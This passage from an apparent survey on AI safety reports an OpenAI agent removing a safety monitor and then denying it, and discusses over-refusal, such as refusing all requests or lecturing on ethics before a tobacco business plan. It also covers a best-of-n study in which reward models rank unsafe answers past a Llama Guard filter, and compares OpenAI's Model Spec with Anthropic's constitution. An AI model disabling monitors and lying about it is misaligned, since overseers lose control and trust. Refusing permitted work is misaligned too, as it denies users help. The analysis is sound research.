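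The example depends on the unsafe responses having the highest scores. If the best safe responses score higher, choosing from more candidates can make the system safer. To see which happens in practice, Wachi and colleagues took 714 harmful requests from existing test sets and generated 256 responses to each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard, a widely used safety model, and ranked those that passed with two different reward models. They used a separate classifier to determine which responses were truly unsafe.

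| Reward model | Unsafe, 1 response | Unsafe, 256 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

Choosing from more responses made the system less safe when they were ranked with Beaver and safer when they were ranked with Skywork. The candidates and the filter were identical, so the difference must come from the ranking. The filter let through unsafe responses and no safe ones in only 1.6% of cases with 256 responses. Nearly all the other unsafe choices happened because an unsafe response outscored an available safe one.

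Beaver's result is probably due to its training as the helpfulness model in Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues trained it on rankings that deliberately ignored harm, so it should give a high score to a complete answer to a dangerous question. In Safe RLHF, a separate cost model penalized harmful answers. Here Llama Guard had that job, and whatever it missed went to Beaver, which had not been trained to penalize harm. Separate scores for helpfulness and harm are easier to understand and adjust, but each depends on the other being right.

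The proposed remedy resembles quantilization. Instead of always taking the top response, the system chooses at random from those that pass the filter, with somewhat higher probabilities for higher scores. If κ (kappa) is the unsafe share of the responses that pass, the probability of an unsafe choice is at most

κ + √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ)),

where C measures how strongly the system favours some responses over others. C is 1 if it ignores the scores. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the limit is about 11%, however many responses the model writes. But the remedy can't remove the unsafe responses that the filter has let through, and it also gives up some of the benefit of a good reward model. With Skywork, it chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for simply taking the top one.

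All the requests were harmful, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. The classifier used to measure true safety is also a model, so some of the apparent hacking may be disagreement between two imperfect models. Wachi and colleagues proved their theorems only for responses that the model writes independently, before any are scored. They suspect that systems that use the scores to guide further attempts would amplify the filter's mistakes more, but they didn't test this. Reinforcement learning against a learned grader uses scores in roughly this way.

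### Firm rules or trained judgement?

Graders and filters need a standard to apply. AI companies now publish long documents on how their models should behave, and the companies differ in how much they try to decide in advance.

OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains its structure. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from the developers of an application or from its users, and when they conflict, the model follows the one with the higher level of authority. This strict order of priority is like a lexicographic objective, except that it ranks instructions instead of scores. A small number of hard rules mostly forbid things such as contributing to catastrophic or physical harm, and neither users nor developers can override them. No user can unlock help with making a bomb, for example. Most of the other rules are defaults.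 If a user asks for a mocking speech about themselves, the model should set aside its default against abuse.

A model could obey these prohibitions by refusing every request, so OpenAI needs the defaults to favor helping the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it violates the Spec if it insists on discussing the ethics first.

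In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The updated document keeps its firm boundaries. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets these boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

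Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the document as a detailed account of the values and behaviour the company wants, with a thorough explanation of the reasons. The constitution is meant for a different reader than OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI writes mainly for people, as a public statement of what its models should do. Anthropic describes the constitution as a crucial part of training that directly shapes how Claude behaves.

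Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the rules of action in OpenAI's document with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's. On this view, the October update widened the gap because OpenAI treated passages about curiosity and love of humanity as style guidance and removed or reduced them, which Mowshowitz considers a mistake. The companies' approaches still overlap considerably, since OpenAI now asks for judgement in cases its rules don't cover.

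OpenAI argues for explicit rules mostly because they help people. Public rules let users tell whether surprising behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice, and dispute the choice if they disagree. They also give staff in different departments a shared text to work from and testers something definite to test. Rules make a model's behaviour more predictable across similar requests, which helps when the model has little information about the user. People disagree about what "helpful and safe" means, and greater intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs are right. OpenAI accepts that a very capable model might infer a lot from an instruction to be helpful and safe, but that instruction alone would leave the model to decide which content to refuse.

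The argument for judgement is that a model that has learned the reason for a rule may be able to apply it to a case nobody thought of, or recognise a case where it doesn't fit. Xue and colleagues' experiments on over-refusal lend this some indirect support, because their training gave the models no reasons for refusing and left them to infer what the harmful requests had in common. OpenAI concedes part of the argument. It compares the Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to interpret it, and it expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on dispositions that rules can't fully capture.

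Developers have to turn either kind of document into training examples and graders' scores, and the resulting model may learn something other than what the document says. According to OpenAI, training can lag behind the text, accidentally contradict it, or miss rare situations. OpenAI adds that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week before the October update, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Clearer wording is unlikely to have prevented that. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

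### When the principles conflict

Few people would object to any of OpenAI's five values, but they often conflict, as Mowshowitz points out. Suppose a user asks a model to send an angry email that the user will probably regret. Faithfulness to the instruction means sending it, while care might mean holding it back. Under the new Spec, the model should warn the user about the likely regret and give them a chance to reconsider, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction of what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. This protects people from a model that overrules them for their own good, but it also means the model must sometimes help with what it expects to be a mistake.

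OpenAI's guidance on side effects tells models to avoid irreversible actions and keep their actions in proportion to the task, while still finishing the job quickly and well. The side-effect penalties in the previous section express the same aims as formulas. In October, OpenAI moved this guidance from the highest level of authority to a level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. However, a new rule at the highest level requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless somebody explicitly tells them otherwise.

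Zhou and colleagues argue that written principles still leave open which objectives apply in a given situation and which are limits that nothing else can outweigh. A breach of privacy, for example, shouldn't become acceptable because the answer is useful. If developers combine the principles into one score, the model may learn the typical trade-off between them but not which ones should never be traded away. Multiplying safety and helpfulness scores solves this for the most severe violations, but not for borderline ones, where principles are most likely to conflict.

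There is little evidence on how models handle such conflicts. In March, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that uses a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI's newer models comply more often than its older ones, which the company attributes mostly to real improvement and a little to judging older models by newer rules. With so few scenarios for each statement, a high score mainly shows that a model follows the provisions one at a time.

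The examples in the Spec may not help much either. OpenAI intends them to be close to difficult boundaries, but Mowshowitz finds that many of the new ones have an answer that is obvious for several reasons, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do when those reasons support different answers. Independent advice is also scarce. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the first guidance on writing such documents and lists eight open problems.

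To find out whether rules or judgement work better, a developer would have to train two copies of one model, one on each kind of document, and give both requests on which the principles conflict. Comparing GPT with Claude wouldn't be enough, because the models differ in nearly everything else. Yuan and colleagues' controlled pair shows that a company can run such an experiment for a reward function.
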